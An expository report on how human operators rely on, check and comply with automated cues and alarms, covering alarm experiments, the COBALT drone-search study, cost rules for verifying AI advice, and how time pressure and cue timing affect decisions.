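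Workload and whether operators can check an alarm also affect compliance. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. Between 10% and 90% of alarms were correct, depending on the group. Among the 35 people who could not check alarms and whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms.

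Few people ignored many alarms when they could check them, which took about 8 seconds. People checked most alarms even in the group where nine in ten were false. Increasing the checking time to 14 seconds changed little. But when people also had another task, 3 of the 12 with the least believable alarms ignored more than 90% of them. False alarms therefore mainly waste time when people can check them, but start to cause missed targets when people are too busy or have no way to check.

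Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that false alarms reduced reliance, although they did not design the experiments to detect this. Even a few misses did affect reliance. When people could check the system and had no extra task, they almost never checked "no alarm" messages that were right 98% of the time, but checked about 40% of those that were right 93% of the time.

Another possible explanation is salience, since a false alarm is often obvious as soon as the operator looks, while a miss may go unnoticed. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) tested this in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* by making both errors equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 among nine blurred digits. A red or green signal before each image indicated whether the 3 was present, and students learned after each answer whether they were right.

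When 95% of the red "target" signals were right, the green signals made students less inclined to report a target. When only 75% of the red signals were right, the green ones had no such effect, even though 90% of the green signals were right in both groups. Making the green signals less accurate did not reduce compliance with the red ones. These students had no second task, so false alarms can reduce reliance even without a heavy workload or a difference in how visible the errors are.

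Fear of missing something important may be part of the reason. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, let 72 students look at similar images again before answering. Some believed they were screening for cancer, and others that they were sorting two types of tissue. When the cue was prone to false alarms, the cancer group often re-checked both "target" and "no target" messages. The tissue group re-checked much less, although the points at stake were the same. Even when the two messages were equally accurate, students re-checked "no target" messages more often.

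The simple salience explanation is therefore the weakest. Workload helps explain why operators delay or ignore alerts, and fear of a miss may explain why they stop relying on the absence of an alert. The structure of the task probably matters too, because an alert about a gauge interrupts tracking, while a message about a suitcase interrupts nothing if screening is the operator's only job. The gauge and baggage experiments differ in reliability, workload and interruptions, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor contributes.

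### Setting the threshold when a miss costs more than an inspection

In these experiments, "more harm" means worse operator performance and excludes any damage a missed target might cause. A designer could accept that false alarms hurt performance more than misses do and still choose a low threshold because the targets are dangerous.

Suppose the drone unit inspects every marked photograph for 30 seconds and never searches the unmarked ones. Lowering the threshold from high to medium finds four more trucks but adds 78 wasted inspections. This is worthwhile if missing a truck is worse than wasting about 20 inspections, or 10 minutes. Lowering it again is worthwhile only if missing a truck is worse than wasting 78 inspections, or 39 minutes.

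These figures assume that the operator inspects every marked photograph. The low threshold marks 19 trucks and the medium threshold marks 18, so an operator who skips just over 5% of the low threshold's alerts at random loses the benefit. Working screeners can skip far more. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport security screeners on simulated X-ray images. When only 30% of alarms were right, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets. If the drone operator ignored half of the true alerts at the medium threshold, the unit would find 9 trucks, fewer than the 14 it could find by inspecting every alert at the high threshold.

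The unit should therefore lower the threshold only as far as its operators can still inspect every alert. Doing so takes 17 minutes at the high threshold, 58 at the medium one and 98 at the low one. An operator with an hour can check every alert at the medium threshold but not at the low one, however serious a miss is. Wickens and Colcombe also caution against applying their favourable result to much lower thresholds, since about 70% of the alerts in their false-alarm-prone condition were right.

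The alert threshold can probably be lower when alerts are easy to check and workload is moderate. Where operators can't check alarms and misses are much worse than false alarms, Manzey and colleagues recommend ordering operators to respond to every alarm, as airlines usually do with collision-avoidance alerts. Hügli and colleagues also advise clear instructions when fewer than half of alarms are right. Adding a "maybe" message to ease the trade-off between misses and false alarms brought no general benefit in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments and sometimes made performance worse.

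A high threshold saves time only if operators don't search the unmarked photographs. At the drone unit's high threshold, the 966 unmarked photographs contain six trucks, and searching them all would take about eight hours. In *Operators׳ adaptation to imperfect automation*, people monitored a system better with a miss-prone alarm that was 68.75% reliable than with no alarm, but the alarm demanded more attention and hurt their relative performance on another task.

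## Choosing between a fast, fallible cue and a slow, accurate one

An operator choosing between a fast cue and a slower, more accurate one should take the fast one if the time it saves when right outweighs the time it wastes when wrong. If a wrong cue can also lead to a wrong report, the operator has to weigh the harm of that error against the time it takes to check the cue.

### The time rule

Suppose a search takes T_fast seconds when the fast cue is right, T_fail seconds when it is wrong, and T_slow seconds with a slow cue that is always right. The operator finds the target in the end whichever cue they choose, so only time is at stake. If the fast cue is right with probability *p*, a search with it takes an average of

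*p* × T_fast + (1 − *p*) × T_fail.

This is less than T_slow when

*p* > (T_fail − T_slow) / (T_fail − T_fast).

The numerator is the time lost, relative to using the slow cue, when the fast cue is wrong. The denominator is that lost time plus the time saved when the fast cue is right.

*Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation* (Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues, 2020) gives times that suit this rule. In its simulated drone-search task, COBALT, people chose between an instant arrow that was sometimes wrong and a slow arrow that was always right but took 5 seconds to appear. A search takes 3 seconds when the fast arrow is right, 15 seconds when it is wrong, and 8 seconds with the slow arrow (5 seconds of waiting and 3 of searching). The threshold is therefore (15 − 8)/(15 − 3), or 58%. These times are illustrative rather than measured averages, and were chosen as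 starting values for a model of how people learn from remembered searches.

With these times, a fast arrow that is right 70% of the time gives an average search of

(0.7 × 3) + (0.3 × 15) = 6.6 seconds,

which is 1.4 seconds shorter than with the slow arrow. A 50% arrow would average 9 seconds, so the operator should wait for the slow one.

The threshold also depends on what the operator does while waiting. Suppose an unaided search is equally likely to end at any moment between 0 and 30 seconds, for an average of 15. An operator who searches during the 5-second wait has a one-in-six chance of finding the target before the slow arrow arrives. This cuts the slow option's average from 8 to 7.1 seconds and raises the threshold to 66%, so the 70% arrow is now only slightly better.

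If a person provides the slow cue, that person's time may count too. Adding 5 seconds of a commander's attention to every slow search brings the total to 13 seconds and lowers the threshold to 17%.

### If the slow cue is still available after a failure

The 15-second figure applies when a long search follows the fast arrow's failure. An operator who can ask for the slow arrow when the fast one fails loses less time. If it takes 3 seconds to follow the fast arrow and see that it is wrong, and 8 more to use the slow one, T_fail is 11 seconds. The threshold falls to (11 − 8)/(11 − 3), or 37.5%.

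An operator who can request both arrows at the start loses no time by trying the fast one first, provided that following a wrong arrow does not take the operator too far from the target. If the fast arrow fails at 3 seconds, the slow one has already been requested, so the search still ends at about 8 seconds.

| What the operator can do | Time when the fast arrow is wrong | Threshold | Average time with a 70% arrow |
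|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a long time after a failure | 15 s | 58% | 6.6 s |
| Request the slow arrow after a failure | 11 s | 37.5% | 5.4 s |
| Request both arrows at the start | 8 s | 0% | 4.5 s |

Requesting both has a drawback if the slow source is a busy person, because 70% of the requests will turn out to be unnecessary.

The threshold also depends on how quickly the operator notices a failure. If the operator takes 6 seconds instead of 3 to notice that the arrow is wrong, T_fail rises to 14 seconds and the threshold in the second row rises from 37.5% to 55%. Hesitation has the same effect. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, students took longer to classify a shape when the aid's advice was wrong than when it was right.

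### The value of knowing when the cue will fail

An operator who knew in advance when the fast arrow would fail could use it in the 70% of searches where it is right and wait for the slow one in the rest. The average would be

(0.7 × 3) + (0.3 × 8) = 4.5 seconds,

or 2.1 seconds less than always taking the fast arrow and searching for a long time after it fails. If the slow arrow is available after a failure, advance knowledge saves only 0.9 seconds, because failures are cheaper.

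Partial knowledge about whether the arrow is right helps if it moves the probability across the threshold for following the arrow. Suppose the software has fresh data in two-thirds of searches, and the arrow is right 90% of the time with fresh data and 30% of the time with old data, so it is still right 70% of the time overall. Without a fallback, the operator should take the fast arrow when the data are fresh and wait when they are old, for an average of 5.5 seconds. But if the arrow were right 75% of the time with fresh data and 65% with old data, the operator should take it in both cases, so knowing the age of the data would save no time.

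Reading such information also takes time. An operator who spends more than 2.1 seconds reading it before each search would do better to ignore it and always use the fast arrow, even if the information predicts every failure.

### The COBALT experiment

*A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency* (Fallon, Blaha and colleagues, 2019) first described the COBALT experiment, using one participant's data to demonstrate a way of measuring workload. Blaha and colleagues later reported the results for all 16 participants. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) gave a fuller account.

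Participants searched for a red circle in an overhead image. The window showed only part of the image, so they moved the view with arrow buttons. Before each search, the image stayed hidden until they chose one of two aids. The automated assistant immediately gave an arrow that pointed to the circle in 70% of trials and to a random place in the other 30%. The "Commander" took 5 seconds to give an arrow, which always pointed to the circle. Participants could search on their own during the wait.

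The display also gave information that could help them choose. The automated arrow failed if only one sensor had detected the target or if the data were more than 24 hours old. There could be up to three sensors, and the data could be up to 36 hours old. Each person worked under four conditions in random order, with 143 trials in each. One condition showed only the age of the data and another only the number of sensors. The other two showed both, either as text or as a picture in which each circle stood for a sensor and brighter circles meant newer data. A person who knew the rule needed both facts to predict every failure.

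#### Choosing an arrow

In every condition, people generally chose the better aid more often than the worse one, but they fell far short of using the information perfectly. A model that closely matched their choices when both facts were displayed selected the fast arrow in 82% of trials, including about half of those in which the arrow was going to fail. With the illustrative times, such choices would save roughly 35% to 45% as much time as perfect use of the information.

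After each condition, participants estimated how often the automated arrow was right. The true figure was always 70%.

| Information shown | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Age of data | 75% | 14 points |
| Number of sensors | 74% | 12 points |
| Both, as text | 82% | 11 points |
| Both, as a picture | 80% | 15 points |

All four averages are too high, but with 16 people only the last two are clearly above 70%. Participants may have overestimated because someone who chose the Commander when the data were old would not have seen the automated arrow fail on that trial. The automated arrow was right on about 77% to 82% of the trials in which people chose it, judging by the model's figures. The estimates are close to that range, so participants may have judged the arrows they used quite accurately.

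Such an overestimate matters if the operator later has to use the fast cue in every search. An operator who expects the cue to be right 82% of the time would plan for searches averaging 5.2 seconds, but the actual average would be 6.6 seconds.

#### Declining to follow a chosen arrow

People who had chosen the fast arrow could still ignore it and search elsewhere. Blaha and colleagues found that when people did this, the arrow had been pointing at the target about three-quarters of the time on average, although this varied widely between people.

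The right baseline is the share of wrong arrows among those people chose, about 18% to 23%, rather than the 30% across all trials. Someone who ignored chosen arrows at random would have been right to do so 18% to 23% of the time, and the participants did little better. This makes sense because the display gave them no new information about the arrow between choosing it and following it. Any doubts about old data or a single sensor should have led them to choose the Commander in the first place.

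Ignoring the fast arrow probably wasted time as well. With a 25% chance of failure and the slow arrow as a fallback, following the fast arrow would take an average of 5 seconds using the illustrative times, compared with 8 seconds for switching to the slow arrow at once. Switching at once is faster only if the fast arrow's chance of failure is above 62.5%.

#### Failures that everyone could see

In COBALT, a wrong arrow disappeared when the participant reached the place it pointed to. The participant could then request the Commander's arrow or keep searching. Following an arrow therefore always revealed whether it was right, so a wrong arrow delayed the participant but didn't produce a wrong answer.

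Many real cues fail less openly. An arrow that wrongly points at a shed stays there, and the operator has to work out that the shed isn't a truck. When Warden and colleagues' arrow pointed at a lookalike, accuracy fell to 13%. The COBALT target was also a plain red circle, which is hard to mistake for part of an aerial photograph. Lebiere and colleagues acknowledge that people who directly see automation fail may come to depend on it differently from people who know it only through a display. They note that operators of remote vehicles may learn of a failure late or not at all.

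The time rule therefore applies to COBALT, but it is incomplete for an operator who might report the shed. T_fail can look very short for that operator because a wrong report ends the search quickly.

### When checking pays

A check is worth making if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Let *w* be the share of wrong cues that a check catches, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong cue, and *C* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

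(1 − *p*) × *w* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose an arrow is right 70% of the time, and the unit wastes two minutes of a second drone's time whenever the operator reports a shed. Zooming in takes 10 seconds and reveals 80% of the wrong arrows. Checking saves an average of 0.3 × 0.8 × 120 = 28.8 seconds, more than the 10 it takes, so the operator should check. If the arrow were right more than about 90% of the time, checking would take longer than it saved, and the operator could stop. If the unit fires on what the operator reports, the loss from a wrong report, *L*, is so large that a 10-second check is nearly always worthwhile, as long as it can catch errors.

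A check that rarely catches errors helps little, even when the errors are serious. If the operator caught only 13% of wrong arrows, as the students did with the lookalikes in Warden and colleagues' study, the check in this example would take 10 seconds and save only 4.7. The operator would need a better way of checking, such as a sharper image or a picture of the target for comparison.

#### The cost of rejecting right cues

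Checks also lead operators to reject some right cues. If *r* is the share of right cues they reject and *M* is the cost of each rejection, the rule becomes

(1 − *p*) × *w* × *L* − *p* × *r* × *M* > *C*.

Suppose the check in the example leads the operator to reject 10% of the correct arrows, and losing a real truck adds five minutes to the unit's search. These rejections add an average of 0.7 × 0.1 × 300 = 21 seconds. The check now adds 31 seconds in total and saves 28.8, so it no longer saves time overall. It would if the operator rejected only 5% of the correct arrows.

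When checking takes no time and both errors are equally bad, the rule reduces to *w*/*r* > *p*/(1 − *p*), the condition for checking to be more accurate than following every location cue. When the cue is poor, it is worth rejecting more often. According to the calculations in *Beyond AI advice*, people score higher by leaning toward rejecting an AI's advice when the AI is less accurate than they are. When the two are equally accurate, leaning neither way is best.

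#### Checking or waiting for the slow cue

An operator who has a slow, accurate cue can use it instead of checking the fast cue, or use it only after rejecting the fast cue. The table compares these options using the COBALT times and the check described above, which catches 80% of wrong arrows and rejects 10% of right ones. Each wrong report adds 120 seconds.

| Policy | Average search time | Wrong reports per 100 searches | Average time including errors |
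|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the fast arrow without checking | 3 s | 30 | 39 s |
| Check the fast arrow, and use the slow one if it fails the check | 15.5 s | 6 | 22.7 s |
| Use the slow arrow | 8 s | 0 | 8 s |

Waiting is clearly best, and would still be best if the slow arrow were wrong 5% of the time, which would bring its total to 14 seconds. Checking the fast arrow would not beat waiting for the perfect slow one here even if the check were instant, because the 6 wrong reports that get through would add an average of 7.2 seconds per search.

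Checking the fast arrow is better than waiting for the slow cue or following the arrow blindly only when errors add fairly little time and a check is very quick. If a wrong report adds 20 seconds and a check takes 1 second, checking averages 7.7 seconds, waiting 8 and blind following 9. So when failures are hidden, the fast arrow loses most of the advantage it had in COBALT.

#### Who pays for the check

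In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026), Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi develop a formal model with a similar checking rule. A worker can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI, and chooses how much effort to put into checking the AI's output. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns.

Their rule also accounts for the fact that a worker who finds an error has to redo the task, which takes effort and may fail. In the drone example, suppose catching a wrong arrow saves 120 seconds only if the operator then finds the truck, and that a new search takes 30 seconds and succeeds 77% of the time. The expected saving from the check falls from 28.8 to about 15 seconds. That is still more than the 10 seconds the check takes, not counting the effect of rejecting correct arrows.

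In this model, small differences in skill can produce large differences in behaviour. For a given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated, so the best share is either all or none. If two workers are almost equally good at catching the AI's errors, one may still do every task by hand while the other delegates every task and checks the results.

In the model, even unbiased operators can check too little, because they do the checking while the organisation may bear most of the loss from an error. If a false report means only 30 seconds of paperwork for the operator, a 10-second check saves them an average of 7.2 seconds. The operator will sensibly skip it, even though the unit loses an average of 28.8 seconds each time. Huang and colleagues show that giving such a worker an AI can benefit the worker but leave the organisation worse off. The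 model is theoretical, so it does not show how common this is.

### Whether people check when it pays

People do not seem to weigh errors and checks exactly as the rule requires. Manzey and colleagues' alarm experiments provide a test, because participants earned two points for a correct response to the alarm system and lost two for a wrong one, so a check that corrected a wrong response was worth four points.

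Someone who ignores every alarm when 10% are right, or obeys every alarm when 90% are right, will be wrong 10% of the time. In either case, a check is worth an average of 0.4 points. When half of the alarms are right, it is worth 2 points. Participants should therefore have checked most often when half of the alarms were right, and less, but equally often, in the 10% and 90% groups.

The 10% group checked far more often than the 90% group, which most often obeyed without checking. Manzey and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought a miss was worse than a false alarm, even though the penalties were equal. They also suggest that people may find an error more excusable when it comes from obeying a machine than from ignoring it.

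The extra checks appear to have lowered participants' scores on their other task, ordering chemicals. In the groups where half of the alarms or fewer were right, people completed about 61 orders per block, compared with 75 in the experiment where participants could not check. People came closer to following the rule only when they had a third task to do. They then ignored most alarms in the group where 10% were right, and obeyed most alarms without checking in the 70% and 90% groups.

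People may also leave a cue unchecked because the help they are given doesn't make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the benefits of engaging with a task against the effort it takes. On this account, an explanation won't reduce over-reliance if using it to check the AI takes as much effort as doing the task themselves. If the software marks a rectangle as a truck, an enlarged picture of that area may therefore help more than a paragraph explaining the label, because the picture makes checking quicker.

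When later work builds on a cue, delaying the check can make an error take longer to fix. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with AI agents that carry out long computer tasks, where one early mistake can spoil everything after it. They built a model that schedules checks to minimise the expected total time, including the time to find and correct errors and redo the work that followed. In an experiment with 48 people, the scheduled checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

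## How a cue's timing and a deadline affect whether people check it

An operator who sees a cue before looking at the evidence may never form an independent judgment, but a cue shown late may leave no time to use it. People tend to accept fewer wrong recommendations if they have to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation or pause before deciding, but both take time. Deadlines make people less accurate, and experiments have had mixed results on whether deadlines also make people depend more on a cue.

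### An instant cue and a delayed one

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, compared a fast cue with a slower, more accurate one in a virtual drone flight. Seventeen people watched a dim landscape pass below and decided whether each object was a target. A marker over the object turned red for "target" or blue for "non-target". The fast cue showed its colour at once and was right 78% of the time. The slow cue took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. With either cue, people had 2.5 seconds to press a button, and later answers did not count. They knew the cue could be wrong and that they should make their own decision.

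| Cue | Accuracy when the cue was right | Accuracy when the cue was wrong | Overall accuracy | Score from always following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 87.1% | 50.2% | 79% | 78% |
| Slow | 90.3% | 61.1% | 87% | 90% |

The overall figures weight the first two columns by each cue's reliability. People caught a larger share of the slow cue's errors, yet they did slightly worse than the slow cue alone. The slow cue made so few errors that rejecting its correct messages hurt their overall results more than catching its wrong ones helped.

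Baker and colleagues conclude that the instant cue led people to comply without thinking, while the delay let them form their own impression first. If so, the delay helped because people looked before the cue appeared. Extra time to check the cue afterwards doesn't explain the benefit, because the instant cue left more time for that.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of timing, because the slow cue was also more accurate. People have better reason to follow a more accurate cue, so the slow cue's accuracy should, if anything, have made its errors harder to reject. Timing is therefore a plausible explanation, but there are others. Some people may have pressed the button before the slow cue appeared, so a wrong message could not have misled them. Each person also saw only about 15 wrong slow cues and 33 wrong fast ones, so a few easy objects could account for part of the difference.

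The study also had no condition without a cue, so we can't tell how many mistakes people would have made anyway in such poor light. The paper describes the blocks inconsistently too. One passage assigns three blocks to each cue, all in poor light, while another divides the same six blocks between low and high workload. A better test would give people a 78% cue and a 90% cue, each with and without the delay.

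The team results are weaker evidence. Baker and colleagues were mainly testing whether brain recordings could improve group decisions, and they simulated teams by combining people's answers afterwards. When the cue was wrong, simulated teams of eight were right 74% of the time with the fast cue and 100% with the slow one. Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to people making less similar errors with the slow cue. But if eight people are each right 61% of the time and their errors are independent, a simple vote is right only about 73% of the time. The simulation weighted answers by response time, which may explain much of the gap between 73% and 100%, perhaps because the quickest answers came before the wrong cue did.

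### Answering before the advice appears

Other experiments vary only when people see the advice. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through logical rules. Participants saw an AI's recommendation and explanation either at the start or after giving a first answer.

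In an experiment with 316 people, some had a timer that pressed them to answer each puzzle quickly. With the timer, people who saw the advice first answered faster and accepted more wrong recommendations than those in the other conditions. This pattern did not appear without the timer. In another experiment, 159 people worked with the timer on for some blocks and off for others. People who had worked under time pressure behaved much the same after the timer was gone, so habits from busy periods may persist when work slows down.

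The order also mattered in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, in which Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. When the advice came before the image, the shorter limit reduced performance both with and without the aid. When the advice came after people's own inspection, the shorter limit reduced performance only without the aid. Rieger and Manzey tested the two orders in separate experiments, so their comparison is less direct than Swaroop and colleagues'. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

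A delay may not help if people do not use it to form a judgment. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people answered science questions with advice from an AI. When their trust in it was low, they saw a message that the AI was thinking for 10 seconds before the advice appeared. This neither improved their accuracy nor made their use of the advice more appropriate. When their trust was high, they had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice before they could answer, which reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Because the first delay targeted under-reliance at low trust and the second targeted over-reliance at high trust, the results do not show that a pause after advice is generally better than one before it.

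Extra time may also lead people to reject good advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were more likely to overrule the AI, whether it was wrong or right. This is only a correlation, and people may take longer when they already doubt the advice.

#### What the delay costs

A location cue saves far less time if operators must answer before seeing it. In Warden and colleagues' 2022 headset experiment, a perfectly accurate arrow roughly halved a 10-second search. If people had to find the object before seeing the arrow, they would still need the full 10 seconds and could use the arrow only to check their answer. Mammography services face a similar choice about when to show readers the computer's marks.

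Answering before seeing the cue is more useful when the cue is yes-or-no, because the operator can then see which cases need a second look. If the drone operator, who is 77% accurate alone, and the cue, which is 90% reliable, make independent errors, they are right about 97% of the time when they agree. The operator can then spend any remaining time on the 28% of photographs where they disagree.

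A forced pause takes less time than a full search, but like any check, it has to prevent enough errors to make up for the time it takes. It is easier to justify when errors are more serious, or when the operator can search during the pause, as people could in COBALT.

### Whether deadlines increase dependence

Operators have good reason to rely more on a cue when they face a deadline, as they do when the task is harder. If haste halves the drone operator's *d′* from 1.5 to 0.75, an ideal operator would overrule the 90% cue about once in 1,000 photographs, compared with 36 times without time pressure. So operators who accept more of the cue's errors under a deadline are not necessarily making a mistake.

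Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, found that people in a simulated drone search depended more on an aid when they had less time. This improved performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was not. Time pressure could therefore correct the common habit of giving reliable aids too little weight, but only if operators know the aid is reliable.

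*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) reports two experiments in which people looked for letters in simulated medical images. Time pressure reduced sensitivity when people worked alone but not when they had a highly reliable aid. People searched less of the image when they were short of time and when they had the aid, which suggests that they followed the aid without checking thoroughly. Even with the aid, they were less sensitive than the aid was on its own.

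#### A luggage search with no increase in dependence

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found no such increase. Forty-five novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images, with either 5 or 10 seconds per image. They uncovered each image through a small window moved with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of the image they searched. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time gave its answer before the image appeared.

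People with 10 seconds were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 83.7% for those with 5 seconds. The aid reduced accuracy slightly, from 88.3% to 86.3%, and this effect did not differ reliably between the two groups. People also stopped searching images without a weapon sooner with the aid, but there was no sign that time pressure strengthened this tendency.

Rieger and colleagues suggest that the time limits in the earlier studies by Rice's group were much tighter and may have forced people to depend on the aid. They add that their own aid was only moderately reliable and the task fairly easy, so it made sense not to depend on the aid too much. That reasoning fits the people with 10 seconds, whose sensitivity was higher than the aid's (2.81 compared with 2.59), better than it fits those with 5 seconds, whose sensitivity was only 1.96.

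The people with 5 seconds also missed about 15% of the weapons, while the aid missed only 1 in 30. They could have found more by following its "target" messages, but they would also have had more false alarms. With only 21 people in the 5-second group and 24 in the other, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate increase in dependence on the aid.

#### More disagreement or more deference

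People can follow an aid more often under time pressure without becoming more willing to defer to it. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 people judge whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, but there was no deadline for answering. People gave a first answer, saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system that they knew was 92.3% accurate, and then gave a final answer.

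| Viewing time | Accuracy of first answer | Accuracy of final answer | Trials on which people changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The first-answer figures follow from the averages that Hua and colleagues report. The system helped most when people had seen the faces for only 2 seconds, and people also changed their answers more often then. Hua and colleagues describe this as greater reliance, but they note that people's first answers were wrong more often, which gave them more occasions to disagree with the system. A rough calculation suggests that people changed their answer in about half the disagreements at every viewing time. If so, the shorter time produced more disagreements but hardly affected how often people changed their answer when they disagreed with the system.

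When the system was wrong, its answer lowered people's accuracy by 44% with 2 seconds of viewing, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10 seconds, relative to their first answers. The differences between viewing times were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. People also had to weigh the system's answer against their memory, because the faces had disappeared.

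#### Larger errors without more frequent ones

Time pressure can affect the size of the errors people accept, and counting those errors can hide this effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts worked alone first and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Each time, they had a time limit for half of the images.

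Experts abandoned a correct first estimate after wrong AI advice about 7% of the time. The time limit did not make this more common, but the resulting errors were larger. The experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, and the time limit increased the AI's influence further. Some of the changed estimates may have had nothing to do with the AI, because experts may answer differently when they see the same image two weeks later. Such variation is less likely to explain why the AI had more influence under the time limit.

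Results are also mixed for decisions other than visual search. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject advice about managing uncrewed vehicles. With 12 seconds, people were worse at deciding when to accept the advice and reported a higher workload. In 2009, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied people matching missiles to missions. Time pressure made participants use the automation more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

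### Warnings that come too early or too late

In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) varied only the timing of a warning. In their first experiment, 46 drivers watched dashcam videos and reported whether a hazard was on the left or the right. On most trials in one block, beeps sounded 500 or 250 milliseconds before the hazard began, as it began, or 100 milliseconds after. Every video contained a hazard, so the beeps were never false alarms, but they didn't indicate which side the hazard was on.

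The beeps helped at all four times, even when they came late. Drivers answered 289 milliseconds after the hazard began when the warning came with the hazard, and 77 milliseconds after it began when the warning came 500 milliseconds earlier. The earlier warning therefore sped up answers by only 212 milliseconds. Drivers seem to have used some of the extra time to look for the hazard instead of answering as soon as they heard the beeps. The earliest warning reduced accuracy by about 3 percentage points compared with no warning, probably because some drivers answered before they could be sure of the side.

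In the second experiment, with 48 new drivers, only half of the videos contained a hazard, and some of the beeps were false alarms. When there was a hazard, the warnings no longer made drivers faster or more accurate, even in the group where 80% of the beeps accompanied a hazard. In the other group, only 50% did, so the beeps carried no information about whether a hazard was present, and it made sense to ignore them.

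Song and Wolfe conclude that drivers tolerate errors in timing better than false alarms. But along with the change in false alarms, drivers in the second experiment first had to decide whether there was a hazard, and they were already about 93% accurate, which left little room for improvement. The result still suggests a limit on how early a useful warning can come, because a system that warns earlier has less evidence and is likely to give more false alarms.

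### When the software acts first

Timing can also determine who does the task when software acts without waiting for approval. In *Timing Within Human-Agent Interaction and its Effects on Team Performance*, Goodman, Miller and colleagues (2016) studied 36 people playing a tablet game in which they drew routes for spaceships to planets of the same colour. A new ship appeared every 2 seconds. In some games, if the player left a ship alone for 2 seconds, a software agent drew a straight route for it, ignoring obstacles and other ships.

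| Average per five-minute game | Playing alone | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| First routes drawn by the player | 126 | 23 |
| Routes redrawn by the player | 22 | 44 |
| Score | 5,802 | 8,043 |

Players left most ships to the agent and corrected its routes, although Goodman and colleagues had expected them to draw most of the routes themselves. This was sensible, because players took an average of 2.6 seconds per ship and could not keep up alone. They also kept checking the agent's work, since they redrew twice as many routes as before. Checking was easy in this game because players could see a bad route on the screen before it caused a collision.

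Goodman and colleagues then used a computer model to predict the effects of agent delays from 0.1 to 11.6 seconds. The simulated players drew 2% to 20% of the first routes when the agent was at least as fast as the average player, and 50% to 95% when it was much slower. But longer delays lowered the team's score and increased the player's workload. The largest drop in score, about 10%, came when the delay rose from 5.6 to 8.6 seconds.

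The predicted increase in human involvement comes partly from an assumption in the model. Goodman and colleagues had no data on how players respond to different delays, so they assumed that each extra second made players about 11 percentage points less likely to leave a ship to the agent. They tested the model only against the original games with the 2-second delay. They worry that people who only supervise will lose track of the situation and miss the agent's errors, though their experiment did not measure whether this happens. Designers who share that concern might still accept a lower score to keep operators involved.

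## How operators learn when a cue is likely to be wrong

Operators who know a cue's average reliability know how far to trust its messages in general. To identify which messages to overrule, they also need evidence about the current case. They can get this evidence from memories of similar cases or from a display that shows how the software reached its answer or the confidence level it assigned.

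### Average reliability and the reliability of one message

Suppose the drone unit's 90% reliable cue goes wrong mostly over snow. In 1,000 photographs, it is right on 880 of the 900 without snow and 20 of the 100 with snow. An operator who always follows the cue is right 900 times.

An operator who knows only the 90% figure might overrule 100 messages at random, which would correct 10 errors but make 90 right answers wrong, leaving 820 correct. An operator who knows that the cue is likely to be wrong about snowy photographs could instead overrule the 100 messages about those, which would correct 80 errors and make 20 right answers wrong, leaving 960 correct.

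The cue's average reliability still helps an operator who looks at the photographs, because it determines how strong the evidence must be to overrule the cue. But it sets the same standard for every photograph. An operator who knows the cue is less reliable on snow can require overwhelming evidence to overrule it on clear ground and very little on snow.

### A memory model of learning from cases

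In the COBALT search task, people could use the age of an instant arrow's data and the number of sensors behind it to learn when the arrow would fail. Blaha and colleagues built a computer model of how people might have learned this. The model stores past cases and uses them to predict the next one, without a separate component for trust.

Each stored case has three parts: what the display showed, which arrow the person chose, and what happened. The outcome includes whether the instant arrow was right and how long the search took. When a new case arrives, each memory gets an activation, which measures how easily it comes to mind:

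activation = ln(Σ *t*^(−0.5)) + noise.

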